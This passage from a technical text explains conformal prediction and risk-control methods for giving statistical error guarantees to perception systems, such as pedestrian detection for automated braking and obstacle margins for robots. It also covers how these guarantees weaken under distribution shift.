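### Groups chosen in advance

Engineers can get a guarantee for each group if they name the groups beforehand. For example, they can sort the calibration images into day and night, compute a separate threshold for each, and apply the one that matches the new image. The rank proof then works within each group, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ in each. While driving, the car must be able to determine which group applies, for example from a clock or a light sensor.

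Boxes can also be grouped by true label. The true label of a new box is unknown, so the method tests each candidate label against that label's own threshold. For example, "pedestrian" enters the set if its score is no higher than the threshold computed from calibration pedestrians. This limits the share of boxed pedestrians whose sets omit "pedestrian". With a single threshold and $\alpha = 0.1$, 99 of 999 calibration scores lie above the threshold, and all 99 could belong to pedestrians.

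When Vovk calibrated the spam filter separately for each label, the omission rates became nearly equal, at 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam. The share of messages with both labels in the prediction set rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Separate thresholds also allow a different target for each class, such as 1 omission in 1,000 for pedestrians and 1 in 20 for static objects.

Each group needs its own calibration data, and Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 examples. Even with 100, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points at a target of 90%. If 1 image in 1,000 shows snow at night, engineers who collect images at random need about 99,000 to get 99 from snowy nights. They need about 10 million to get a finite threshold at all for an omission rate of 1 in 10,000 in that group. They can avoid most of this work by deliberately driving on snowy nights,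 because the group's guarantee requires only that its calibration images be exchangeable with the snowy-night images the car will encounter.

Separate thresholds work only if each image belongs to one group. In practice, an engineer may want coverage for night, for rain and for motorways, and a rainy night on a motorway belongs to all three. Splitting the data into every combination quickly produces groups that are too small. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to handle overlapping groups. Their threshold for an image is a sum of adjustments, one for each group to which the image belongs. They fit the adjustments to the calibration scores with quantile regression, which finds a threshold that a chosen share of scores stays below, and they include the new image in the fit. For each group $G$ in a list of $|\mathcal{G}|$ groups,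 the coverage satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X \in G)}.$$

The right-hand side shows how much calibration data is needed to keep coverage close to the target. With 9,999 calibration images and 20 groups, coverage in a group that makes up 10% of images exceeds the target by at most 2 percentage points. For a group that makes up 1%, this limit rises to 20 points. At a target of 90%, the upper bound on coverage is then above 100%, so it no longer rules out sets that contain every label. Gibbs and colleagues also offer a randomized version with coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ in every group.

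The method needs a new calculation for every image, which is inconvenient in a moving car. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also reports that its prediction sets were significantly larger than optimal, partly because its guarantee is stronger. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a single regression for all new inputs and allows groups that depend on both the input and the label, such as pedestrians at night. The paper tests the method on predicting income and detecting toxic comments, so its performance on street scenes is unknown.

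These methods have limits, but the blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* points out that it would be a mistake to dismiss conformal prediction because its simplest form guarantees only an average. The post also objects to a *Nature Medicine* commentary that makes the opposite error by describing the method as producing "personalized measures of uncertainty". A guarantee for pedestrians at night is an average over all such pedestrians, not a probability for the particular person in front of the car.

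### Looking for uneven coverage

Engineers may not know in advance which conditions have poor coverage. The usual check sorts test images into groups, often with a clustering algorithm, and averages the distance between each group's coverage and the target. When the groups are small, chance alone makes this average large. If coverage is exactly 90% everywhere and each group has 20 images, the average distance is still about 5 percentage points. Another check searches for the slice of the data with the worst coverage, but with limited test data it tends to find a slice where measured coverage is low by chance, which exaggerates the problem.

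Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a second classifier to predict, from the image alone, whether the prediction set will contain the true label. If coverage is 90% for every image, no classifier can do better than always answering 0.9. If one does better on images it was not trained on, coverage must be uneven. Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), is the difference in average loss:

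$$\text{ERT} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(1-\alpha,\, Z)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h(X),\, Z)\bigr]$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise, $h(X)$ is the second classifier's prediction, and $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error. In the example with 95% coverage by day and 45% at night, a constant prediction of 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.09. A classifier that has learned to recognise night predicts 0.95 by day and 0.45 at night, and has an error of 0.0675. The difference of 0.0225 is the average squared distance between the coverage in each condition and the target. With a different loss, ERT gives the average absolute distance, which is 9 percentage points here.

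Apart from sampling noise, the measure never overestimates how uneven coverage is, because an imperfect classifier can find only part of the unevenness. A clearly positive value is therefore good evidence that some conditions have poor coverage, and the classifier's predictions suggest which ones. A value near zero is much weaker evidence that coverage is even, because the classifier may have been too simple to find the pattern, or the test data may contain too few snowy nights to show it.

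### What coverage leaves out

A poor network gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. If a network produced its scores at random, each of three labels would enter the set 90% of the time, so the sets would cover the true label 90% of the time but contain 2.7 labels on average. Anyone who reports coverage should therefore also report set size. If a car received {pedestrian, cyclist, static object} for most boxes, it would have almost no information about what was in them and would spend most of its time in fallback.

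A small set can also occur when the network fails to recognize an object, because the nonconformity score measures how badly a label fits the network's output, not how unusual the image is. If the network gives a strange object a softmax probability of 0.99 for "static object", the set will contain only that label. The guarantee accounts for such cases only at the rate at which they occur in the calibration data, so it does not cover an increase in operation.

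Coverage is also different from selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs. Suppose the braking system accepts a box only if its set contains exactly one label. Of 1,000 boxes, 500 have such a set, and 80 of those labels are wrong. The other 500 have larger sets, of which 20 omit the true label. Coverage is the promised 90%, but selective risk is 16%. With the same coverage, it could reach 20%, because all 100 omissions could fall among the accepted boxes. Limiting selective risk requires related methods that control it directly.

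Finally, coverage does not weight errors by the harm they could cause. Separate thresholds for each class can limit how often the prediction sets for real pedestrians omit "pedestrian", but an omission counts the same whether the pedestrian is a child on the pavement or a child in front of the car. Like selective risk, coverage also excludes every pedestrian the detector fails to box.

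## Can a perception system be given a guaranteed error rate?

Coverage limits how often a prediction set omits the true label. The engineers of the braking system also want to limit other errors, such as missing a pedestrian or accepting a wrong label. To do this, they can give each calibration image a loss, a number that measures how badly the system did on it. The loss might be 1 if the system accepted a wrong label and 0 otherwise, or the share of pedestrians in the image that the detector missed. Statisticians call the expected loss on a new image the risk.

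The engineers then choose a limit for the risk and use the held-out calibration set to find a threshold that meets it. As with coverage, some methods guarantee that the risk stays within the limit only on average over calibration sets, while others guarantee it for a stated share of calibration sets, such as 95%.

### Limiting the error rate among accepted outputs

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents an early method for deep networks, called selection with guaranteed risk. The algorithm takes a trained classifier, a target selective risk and an allowed failure probability $\delta$.

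1. Sort the $m$ calibration images by confidence score and place the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted images $a$ and the errors $e$ among them, and compute an upper limit $b$ on the selective risk.
3. If $b$ is below the target, try a looser threshold. Otherwise try a stricter one, halving the search range each time.
4. Stop after $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps and output the last threshold with its limit.

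The upper limit is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{a}{j} b^j (1-b)^{a-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

This is the binomial calculation used earlier to plan a test, with $\delta$ divided by $k$ because the search tests $k$ thresholds. The images must be independent draws from one distribution. The limit is meant to hold for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 ImageNet images for calibration and the same number for testing, with $\delta = 0.001$. They chose the plain softmax score because Monte Carlo dropout did much worse. At an acceptance rate of 60%, about 10% of accepted images were misclassified with softmax and more than 20% with dropout. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 network.

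| What counts as correct | Target selective risk | Selective risk on test images | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label among the five highest scores | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |
| True label has the highest score | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| True label has the highest score | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| True label has the highest score | 10% | 9.9% | 65% |

The first row is the paper's main result, a 2% error rate "guaranteed with probability 99.9%". The second row is more relevant to a braking system, which acts on a single label. In that row, the classifier rejected about three images in four.

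The calibration figures do not support the 99.9% confidence. In the first row, about 14,800 accepted calibration images had an error rate of 1.81%, or about 269 errors. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $k = 15$, the formula above gives a limit of about 2.3%, but the paper reports 2.0%. A limit of 2.0% holds with only about 95% confidence, even before correcting for the 15 tests. The proof sketch also assumes that each threshold is fixed in advance, but the search chooses each one based on the errors at earlier thresholds. Later methods handle this second problem more carefully.

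### Losses that never rise as the sets grow

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extended guarantees of this kind to errors that differ in severity. In the paper's example, a brain-scan classifier outputs a set of possible diagnoses. Omitting a stroke from the set has a loss of 100, while omitting "normal" has a loss of 0.1. The braking system could have a loss of 1 when a set omits a real pedestrian and 0.05 when it omits a static object.

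The method has a parameter $\lambda$, and increasing it makes the sets larger. For each value of $\lambda$, the method uses the calibration data to compute an upper confidence limit on the risk. It then selects the smallest $\lambda$ for which the limit is below $\alpha$ at that value and at every larger one. The true risk at the selected $\lambda$ is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set.

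Trying many values of $\lambda$ requires no correction, because larger sets never increase the loss. The true risk therefore never rises as $\lambda$ increases, and it crosses $\alpha$ only once. The method can select a value that is too small only if the upper confidence limit at that crossing point is too low, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

The guarantee requires that the calibration images be independent and come from the same distribution as the new images, and that the largest possible prediction set have zero risk. The network's training data may come from a different distribution.

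When the target risk is small, whether a system passes can depend on the choice of confidence limit. Suppose the engineers have 999 images and want a risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The simplest limit adds 3.9 percentage points to the average loss, the same margin as in Vovk's crude formula for coverage, so the system would fail even if the loss were zero on every image. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the exact binomial limit allows up to four images with a loss of 1. For losses between 0 and 1, Bates and colleagues recommend a limit that is tighter when the losses vary little.

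### Conformal risk control

An average guarantee allows the engineers more calibration errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proposed a rule that takes only one line. For losses between 0 and 1, it selects the least cautious setting $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration image $i$. The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the worst possible loss on the new image.

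Suppose each of 999 calibration images comes from a different drive and contains at least one pedestrian, and the loss is the share of the image's pedestrians that the detector misses. With a limit of 1%, the numerator can be at most 10, so the summed calibration loss can be at most 9. The engineers gradually lower the detector's score threshold so that it keeps more boxes. The losses in this table are invented.

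| Lowest score kept | Summed loss on 999 images | (Sum + 1) / 1,000 | Meets the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 42.5 | 4.35% | No |
| 0.10 | 16.0 | 1.70% | No |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 1.05% | No |
| 0.03 | 8.5 | 0.95% | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.05, the average calibration loss is below 1%, but the sum of the losses is above 9, so the rule lowers the threshold to 0.03. The lower threshold also keeps more false boxes, and the guarantee does not limit how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

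The proof resembles the one for coverage. If the engineers also knew the losses on the new image, they could choose the least cautious threshold with an average loss of at most 1% over all 1,000 images. If the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most 1%. The actual rule uses a loss of 1 for the new image, so it selects a threshold at least as cautious as that one. More caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 1%.

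This argument requires exchangeable images, bounded losses and a loss that never rises as the threshold is lowered. The most cautious setting must also meet the limit on every image. A detector may not satisfy this condition, because lowering the threshold cannot recover a pedestrian for whom the network produces no candidate box. The engineers could add a final setting that sends every frame to the fallback and assign it a loss of zero. But if pedestrians without candidate boxes contribute more than 9 to the summed loss, the rule will select that setting and the car will stay in fallback.

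The choice of calibration images also matters. If only one image in ten contains a pedestrian and the rest count as zero loss, a risk of 1% allows the detector to miss, on average, 10% of the pedestrians in the images that contain them. The engineers can avoid this by calibrating only on images with pedestrians, as in the example.

The guarantee holds on average over both the calibration set and the new image. When every loss is 0 or 1, the rule gives the same threshold as ordinary conformal prediction, and the risk varies between calibration sets in the same way. With 999 images, continuous scores and a limit of 1%, the true risk exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and exceeds 1.6% for about 5%. This is why the rule allows nine errors when risk-controlling prediction sets allow only four.

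Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of polyps in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the network missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they set the same limit for the share of object classes omitted from the output. With 4,000 calibration images, the average was 9.96% and the standard deviation 0.52 points. Both averages are just below the limit, as the theory predicts, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

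*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid rule of this kind, still assuming only that the data are exchangeable.

### When more caution can raise the error rate

These methods can't be applied directly to selective risk, because a stricter threshold can raise it. In the earlier example with 1,000 boxes, tightening the threshold raised the selective risk from 1.1% to 10%, because it removed a larger share of the correct boxes than of the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that if a stricter threshold can raise the loss, their rule can result in a true risk close to the largest possible loss.

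One fix is to replace each image's loss at a given setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but works well only if the original loss nearly always falls as the setting becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extend the theory to losses that can rise.

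The engineers could also limit the remaining error rate, which never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but the selective risk can still be high when this rate is low.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles selective risk directly by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds $\alpha$. The p-value is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer among the accepted outputs if their true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold meets the limit.

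When the engineers test many thresholds, one whose true risk is too high is more likely to pass by luck. They can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, as described earlier, or by using fixed sequence testing. In fixed sequence testing, they choose an order before looking at the calibration data, test each threshold at the full level $\delta$, and stop at the first one that fails. They can make a false claim only if the first threshold in the order whose true risk is too high passes its test. The probability of this is at most $\delta$ because it requires passing a single test at that level.

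Suppose the engineers have 5,000 calibration boxes, each from a different drive, and want a selective risk of at most 1% with $\delta = 0.05$. These counts are again invented.

| Score threshold | Accepted boxes | Wrong labels among them | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 6 | below 0.001 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 17 | 0.007 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 3,600 | 31 | 0.23 | Fail, so stop |

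They would use a threshold of 0.95, which has an acceptance rate of 60%. At 0.90, the observed selective risk of 0.86% is also below the 1% limit, but 31 errors are too many to rule out a true risk above it.

The order in which the engineers test thresholds matters. If they had started with a threshold of 0.999 that accepted only 200 boxes, even zero errors would have given a p-value of 0.13. The first test would have failed and left them with no usable threshold. The zero-failure bound applies here too, so a threshold must accept at least 299 boxes to pass at these settings, and about ten times as many for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

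The guarantee requires independent draws and holds for at least a share $1-\delta$ of calibration sets. When it holds, the error rate among accepted boxes is at most 1 in 100, which is the kind of limit the engineers wanted at the outset.

Learn then Test can also limit several risks at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated this on COCO with a detector that outlines each object and gives it a set of possible labels. They adjusted three settings, one for which objects to keep, one for how large to draw the outlines and one for how many labels to include. With 3,000 calibration images and $\delta = 0.1$, they tested 6,250 combinations against three requirements:

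- The detector must find and correctly label at least 50% of the objects in an image, on average.
- The outlines must have an average overlap of at least 50% with the true ones, measured as intersection over union.
- The label sets must contain the true label for at least 75% of detections.

Errors are measured per image, with missed objects counting against the first requirement and false detections against the other two. All three limits held at once, but a limit that lets a detector miss half the objects is far too weak for braking. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that every guarantee in the paper is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across images.

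### Boxes around signals and vehicles

A detector can find an object and label it correctly but place its bounding box badly. Conformal methods can correct for this by adding a margin around each box.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied these methods to detecting signals on French railway lines. They used 3,414 images containing 3,508 signals, taken from 41 videos filmed from the train driver's viewpoint. One design treated each signal as a separate unit. They paired each predicted box with a true one and measured how much the predicted box would have to grow to enclose it. A conformal threshold on these measurements set the margin to add to new boxes, either in pixels or as a proportion of the box's size.

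Andéol and colleagues stress that this guarantee applies only to signals the detector has found. A train could pass a red signal that the detector missed entirely, and this would not count as an error.

Another design takes the image as the unit and uses conformal risk control to limit the average share of signal pixels that the enlarged boxes leave uncovered. This kind of loss can include missed signals, because their pixels remain uncovered. However, the data may omit some of these signals. Andéol and colleagues selected frames by running another detector over the videos with a low threshold, then labelled every visible signal in those frames by hand. A signal that this detector missed could enter the data only if something else triggered a detection in the same frame.

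The images are also not clearly independent. Andéol and colleagues kept detections at least five seconds apart to avoid showing the same signal twice, but each video still supplied 83 images on average, taken with the same camera and often in similar weather. If only the videos are independent of each other, the effective sample size is 41, and calibrating on all of them would still give no finite margin for coverage above 97.6%.

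A margin that suits a lorry may be much too wide for a pedestrian. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) therefore calibrates a separate margin for each class. The true class of a new object is unknown, so the method first produces a set of possible classes and then uses the widest margin among them.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested this two-step method on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, and compared fixed margins with margins scaled by the network's estimate of how uncertain each box is. Each of a box's four coordinates gets its own interval. If each interval may fail 10% of the time, the whole box is only guaranteed to be right at least 60% of the time, because the four error rates can add up to 40%.

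| Method on KITTI | Target for the whole box | Measured, fixed / scaled margins | Overlap with true box, fixed / scaled margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same calibration for all classes, 10% per coordinate | 60% | 75% / 72% | 75% / 80% |
| Two-step, 10% per coordinate | 60% | 77% / 76% | 68% / 77% |
| Two-step, 5% per coordinate | 80% | 88% / 88% | 59% / 70% |

Measured coverage is well above the target because errors in the four coordinates tend to occur together. Scaled margins fit the true boxes better in every row. Raising the target from 60% to 80% already made the boxes noticeably looser, and braking would need a far higher target. Ries and colleagues calibrated on 80% of 1,589 predictions, too few to give finite margins for any target above about 99.7%.

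The label sets were designed to contain the true label 99% of the time and did so 99.85% of the time, with an average of 1.77 labels per set. The classifier alone was more than 99% accurate, so most objects didn't need the extra label to reach the target. Ries and colleagues left two other driving datasets, BDD and CODA, out of the two-step test because their uncertain labels would have made the sets too large.

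Timans and colleagues multiply the guarantees for the label and the box, which assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. Ries and colleagues make the milder assumption that the errors don't tend to exclude each other. Neither assumption improves the joint guarantee much. With allowed error rates of 1% for the label and 20% for the box, multiplying the guarantees gives 79.2%, while adding the error rates gives a guarantee of 79% without any assumption about how the errors are related.

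The guarantee in these experiments applies only to predicted boxes matched to real objects, so, as in the first railway design, it does not cover objects the detector misses.

### Accepting or rejecting single pixels

Networks that label every pixel partly avoid this problem. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) tests selective prediction on street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. Three networks labelled each pixel as path, object or background. For each predicted class, the researchers chose the loosest uncertainty threshold that kept the error rate among accepted calibration pixels at or below the target.

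Unlike the methods above, that rule doesn't account for sampling error or for the fact that selective risk can rise as well as fall with the threshold. The table shows the results for object pixels in scenes from the same dataset, with a target error rate of 1%.

| Network | Object pixels accepted | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83% | 8.7% |
| Mask2Former | 86% | 9.5% |
| SegFormer | 59% | 8.0% |

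All three networks exceeded the target at least eightfold. SegFormer did even worse on the path class, with a reported error rate of 35% against a target of 10%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's 93% precision for the same class, so the two may have been calculated differently. Either way, the procedure falls short of the "guarantees" in the paper's title.

Pixels are also even poorer independent units than frames, because neighbouring pixels usually share the same label and the same error.

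Undetected objects can also distort the labels. The researchers made the labels by detecting objects with one network, outlining them with a second, and then separating path from other surfaces by colour. They checked only a subset by eye. If the first network missed a pedestrian, a network under test could miss the same pedestrian without being marked wrong.

### From boxes to collisions

Limiting the errors in individual images does not directly limit collisions, because a robot's movements affect what its camera records. If the robot overlooks a chair and steers into what it takes to be a gap, it will next see the chair from an angle that may be rare in the calibration data. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating each room, rather than each image, as one calibration example.

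One study ran a pretrained detector in 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs, from the same 2,000 robot positions in every room. A room's score is the smallest margin by which the predicted boxes must be enlarged to enclose all the visible chairs from every position. Conformal prediction uses these scores to set one margin for new rooms. Because each score depends on the worst position, the guarantee holds whichever of those positions the robot visits.

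Dixit and colleagues wanted the margin to be too small in at most 15% of new rooms, with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration rooms. To get that confidence from 400 rooms, they had to calibrate for a failure rate of about 11%. The resulting margin was about 0.75 metres on every side of every box.

Such large boxes could block a small room completely. However, if the margin is large enough, each new view can only shrink the space that might be occupied. The robot therefore keeps a map of the places that might contain a chair and removes any that a later view shows to be free. The planner treats hidden areas as unknown and never lets the robot enter a state from which it could not avoid a collision. If the perception guarantee holds in a room and the planner works as specified, the robot will not hit a chair there. The collision rate over new rooms is then also at most 15%.

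This design counts a missed chair if the chair is visible. The room gets a high score because another chair's box would have to grow until it covered the missed one. If the detector produced no boxes, no margin would be enough.

The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. Dixit and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real rooms at speeds up to 0.8 metres per second, and it was safe in 90% of them. For comparison, they calibrated another margin on the average error across positions instead of the error at the worst position. This margin was 0.02 metres, and with it the robot collided with a chair in half of the real rooms. The result is strong evidence that it matters whether a margin is calibrated on average or worst-position errors.

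The real-world test provides weaker evidence for the 15% limit itself. Three failures in 30 rooms are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24% at 95% confidence. The real rooms also contained four to eight chairs, more than most calibration rooms did, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

The margin depends on the detector and the amount of calibration data. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 of the 400 rooms to train the detector further and the other 200 to calibrate it, the margin fell to 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of simulated rooms. When they used 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in 76%.

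Limiting failures to 1 in 1,000 rooms at the same confidence would require about 4,600 calibration rooms, and the margin would have to be large enough for the worst of them. The method also assumes that obstacles do not move, so it does not cover pedestrians or other cars.

*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less cautious way to choose actions from predictions. The usual approach builds a prediction set, such as the places a pedestrian might be in two seconds, and keeps only the manoeuvres that are safe for every place in the set. This can needlessly exclude useful manoeuvres. Even if the pedestrian ends up outside the set, every manoeuvre the planner kept may still be safe, for instance if the pedestrian is on the far pavement.

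Bao and colleagues therefore calibrate the set of manoeuvres directly. For each recorded situation, they find the lowest level of caution at which every remaining manoeuvre would have been safe. They then use a conformal threshold on these levels to choose the set for a new situation. If the situations are exchangeable, all the manoeuvres in the set are safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$, on average over calibration sets. For the families of sets they study, this set always includes every manoeuvre that the usual approach would keep.

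For moving road users, the method depends on knowing which manoeuvres would have been safe in each recorded situation. A recording shows what a pedestrian did while the car braked, but not whether they would have stepped back if the car had kept going.

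## What is left of a guarantee when operating conditions change?

Conformal prediction works because a new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose the braking system's engineers collect calibration images in summer, and customers drive the car in winter. If winter images tend to have higher nonconformity scores, more of them exceed the threshold and more prediction sets omit the true label. Limits on selective risk or missed pedestrians also lose their guarantee, because their thresholds come from summer images too.

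### Three kinds of change

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the relation between an image and its right label stays the same. In the earlier example, coverage was 95% by day and 45% at night, which averaged 90% because only 10% of the images came from night drives. If half of all winter images come from night drives, coverage falls to

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.70,$$

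although neither the network nor the threshold has changed.

In label shift, some kinds of object become more or less common, but each kind looks the same as before. Suppose 20% of boxes contain pedestrians, and coverage is 70% for those boxes and 95% for the rest. Average coverage is then 90%. On a shopping street where 60% of boxes contain pedestrians, it falls to 80%.

The relation between image and label can also change, which researchers often call concept shift. A dark upright shape at the roadside might nearly always be a marker post in one region and often a person in another. Or annotators might have labelled e-scooter riders as pedestrians before an authority decided to count them as cyclists. The old labelled data contain no information about such a change, so reweighting them cannot correct for it.

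*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows two of these problems on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Coverage met its target on images from the calibration data's source, but not on images from a different source. It also missed the target when the researchers changed only how often each label occurred within the original source. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new source restored coverage there.

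Recalibration is the simplest repair and works for all three kinds of change, but it requires labelled data from the new conditions. The car has no valid guarantee until engineers have collected that data. The other repairs are meant to need less of it.

### How far coverage can fall

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures the loss of coverage on ImageNet. After calibration on 1,000 clean images, average coverage on noisy copies of the other 49,000 fell from 87% at the weakest noise level to 50% at the strongest. Methods designed to tolerate shift kept coverage higher, but they also did worse as the noise increased, and their prediction sets grew steeply with the amount of shift they allowed for.

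Coverage can fall without the prediction sets getting larger. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) calibrated five classifiers of kidney disease with a coverage target of 90% and applied them to patients from another hospital. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%. One classifier still gave every new patient a set with exactly one label. Its coverage was 23.7%, which matches the share of patients who had the disease, so it had probably labelled everyone as ill. Eniolade calls this a stress test, because there were only 97 new patients and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing for all of them. Even so, a system that used that classifier and fell back only when a set had several labels would not have fallen back for any of these patients.

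### Reweighting the calibration data

If the engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct the threshold without new labels. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration image a weight $w(x)$, the density of such images in operation divided by their density in the calibration data. For a new image $x$, calibration image $i$ then counts for a share

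$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and the threshold is the smallest score at which the shares of the calibration images scoring no higher add up to at least $1-\alpha$. The new image's own share never enters that sum, as if its score were infinite. Under covariate shift, this restores an average coverage of at least $1-\alpha$.

In the winter example, night images rise from 10% to 50% of the images and get a weight of 5, while day images fall from 90% to 50% and get a weight of about 0.56. The threshold then depends much more on the night images, and coverage over the winter mix returns to at least 90%. The guarantee is still marginal, so coverage can remain lower at night than by day.

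The first cost is a smaller effective sample. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common approximation for it:

$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(X_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}$$

The 999 calibration images, 100 taken at night and 899 by day, count as only about 360, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

Some guarantees for the calibration set in hand weaken even more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small region of inputs is about 21 times as common in operation as in calibration, and everything else is about as common as before. In bounds that depend on the largest weight, the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. By the approximation above, the effective sample shrinks by less than a quarter, so these bounds can require far more data than the shift makes necessary.

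Reweighting also needs enough calibration examples of the condition that has become more common. Suppose only 1 of the 999 calibration images was taken at night, matching a true share of 1 in 1,000, but half of all winter images are night images. The night calibration image and each new night image then get a weight of 500. A new night image takes one third of the total weight, which leaves the calibration images with two thirds, less than the required 90%. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the prediction set for every new night image contains all the labels. If the calibration distribution contains no night images, the ratio does not exist and the guarantee does not apply.

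The most serious difficulty is usually estimating the ratio, because nobody knows the density of camera images. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled operating inputs. If the classifier gives an input $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of being an operating input, the estimated weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without shift and 82.2% with it. Under shift, the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated with either of two classifiers raised it to 91.0%. One classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of coming from the shifted data, which would have made its weight infinite, so they limited that classifier's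 probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

A camera image has millions of input values instead of five. A classifier could probably separate summer images from winter images almost perfectly, and most weights would then be close to zero or enormous. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a workaround for cases where a simple variable drives the change. If only the share of night drives has changed and night images still look the same, the engineers need only the ratio of the new and old shares, as in the winter example. This assumption is strong, since winter nights may also bring wet roads and dirty lenses.

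A similar correction works for label shift. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the weights then depend on the label instead of the image, so engineers need to know how often each kind of object occurs in operation. They don't need to know this if they use a separate threshold for each true label. Coverage for pedestrians then stays the same however many there are, provided they look the same as before.

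*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that coverage can survive an unknown change in the mix of data. The paper tests an image classifier on 100 random mixtures of 26 kinds of data, with a coverage target of 95%. Standard conformal prediction missed the target on many mixtures. The paper's adaptive method kept coverage close to 95% without being told which kind of data each image came from, and did as well as a method given the exact proportions of each mixture. This is good evidence that changing proportions are a manageable problem. Data of a kind absent from calibration would be a different and harder problem.

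### Bounding the lost coverage

Instead of correcting for a shift, engineers can ask how much damage it could do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, answer this with the total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. They give calibration image $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and prove that

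$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}\bigl(R(Z), R(Z^i)\bigr)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of calibration images followed by the new one, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new image and image $i$ swapped, and $R$ turns a sequence into its nonconformity scores. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution, so the loss is zero. The formula holds without any assumption about the data, and it applies to ordinary conformal prediction when all weights equal 1.

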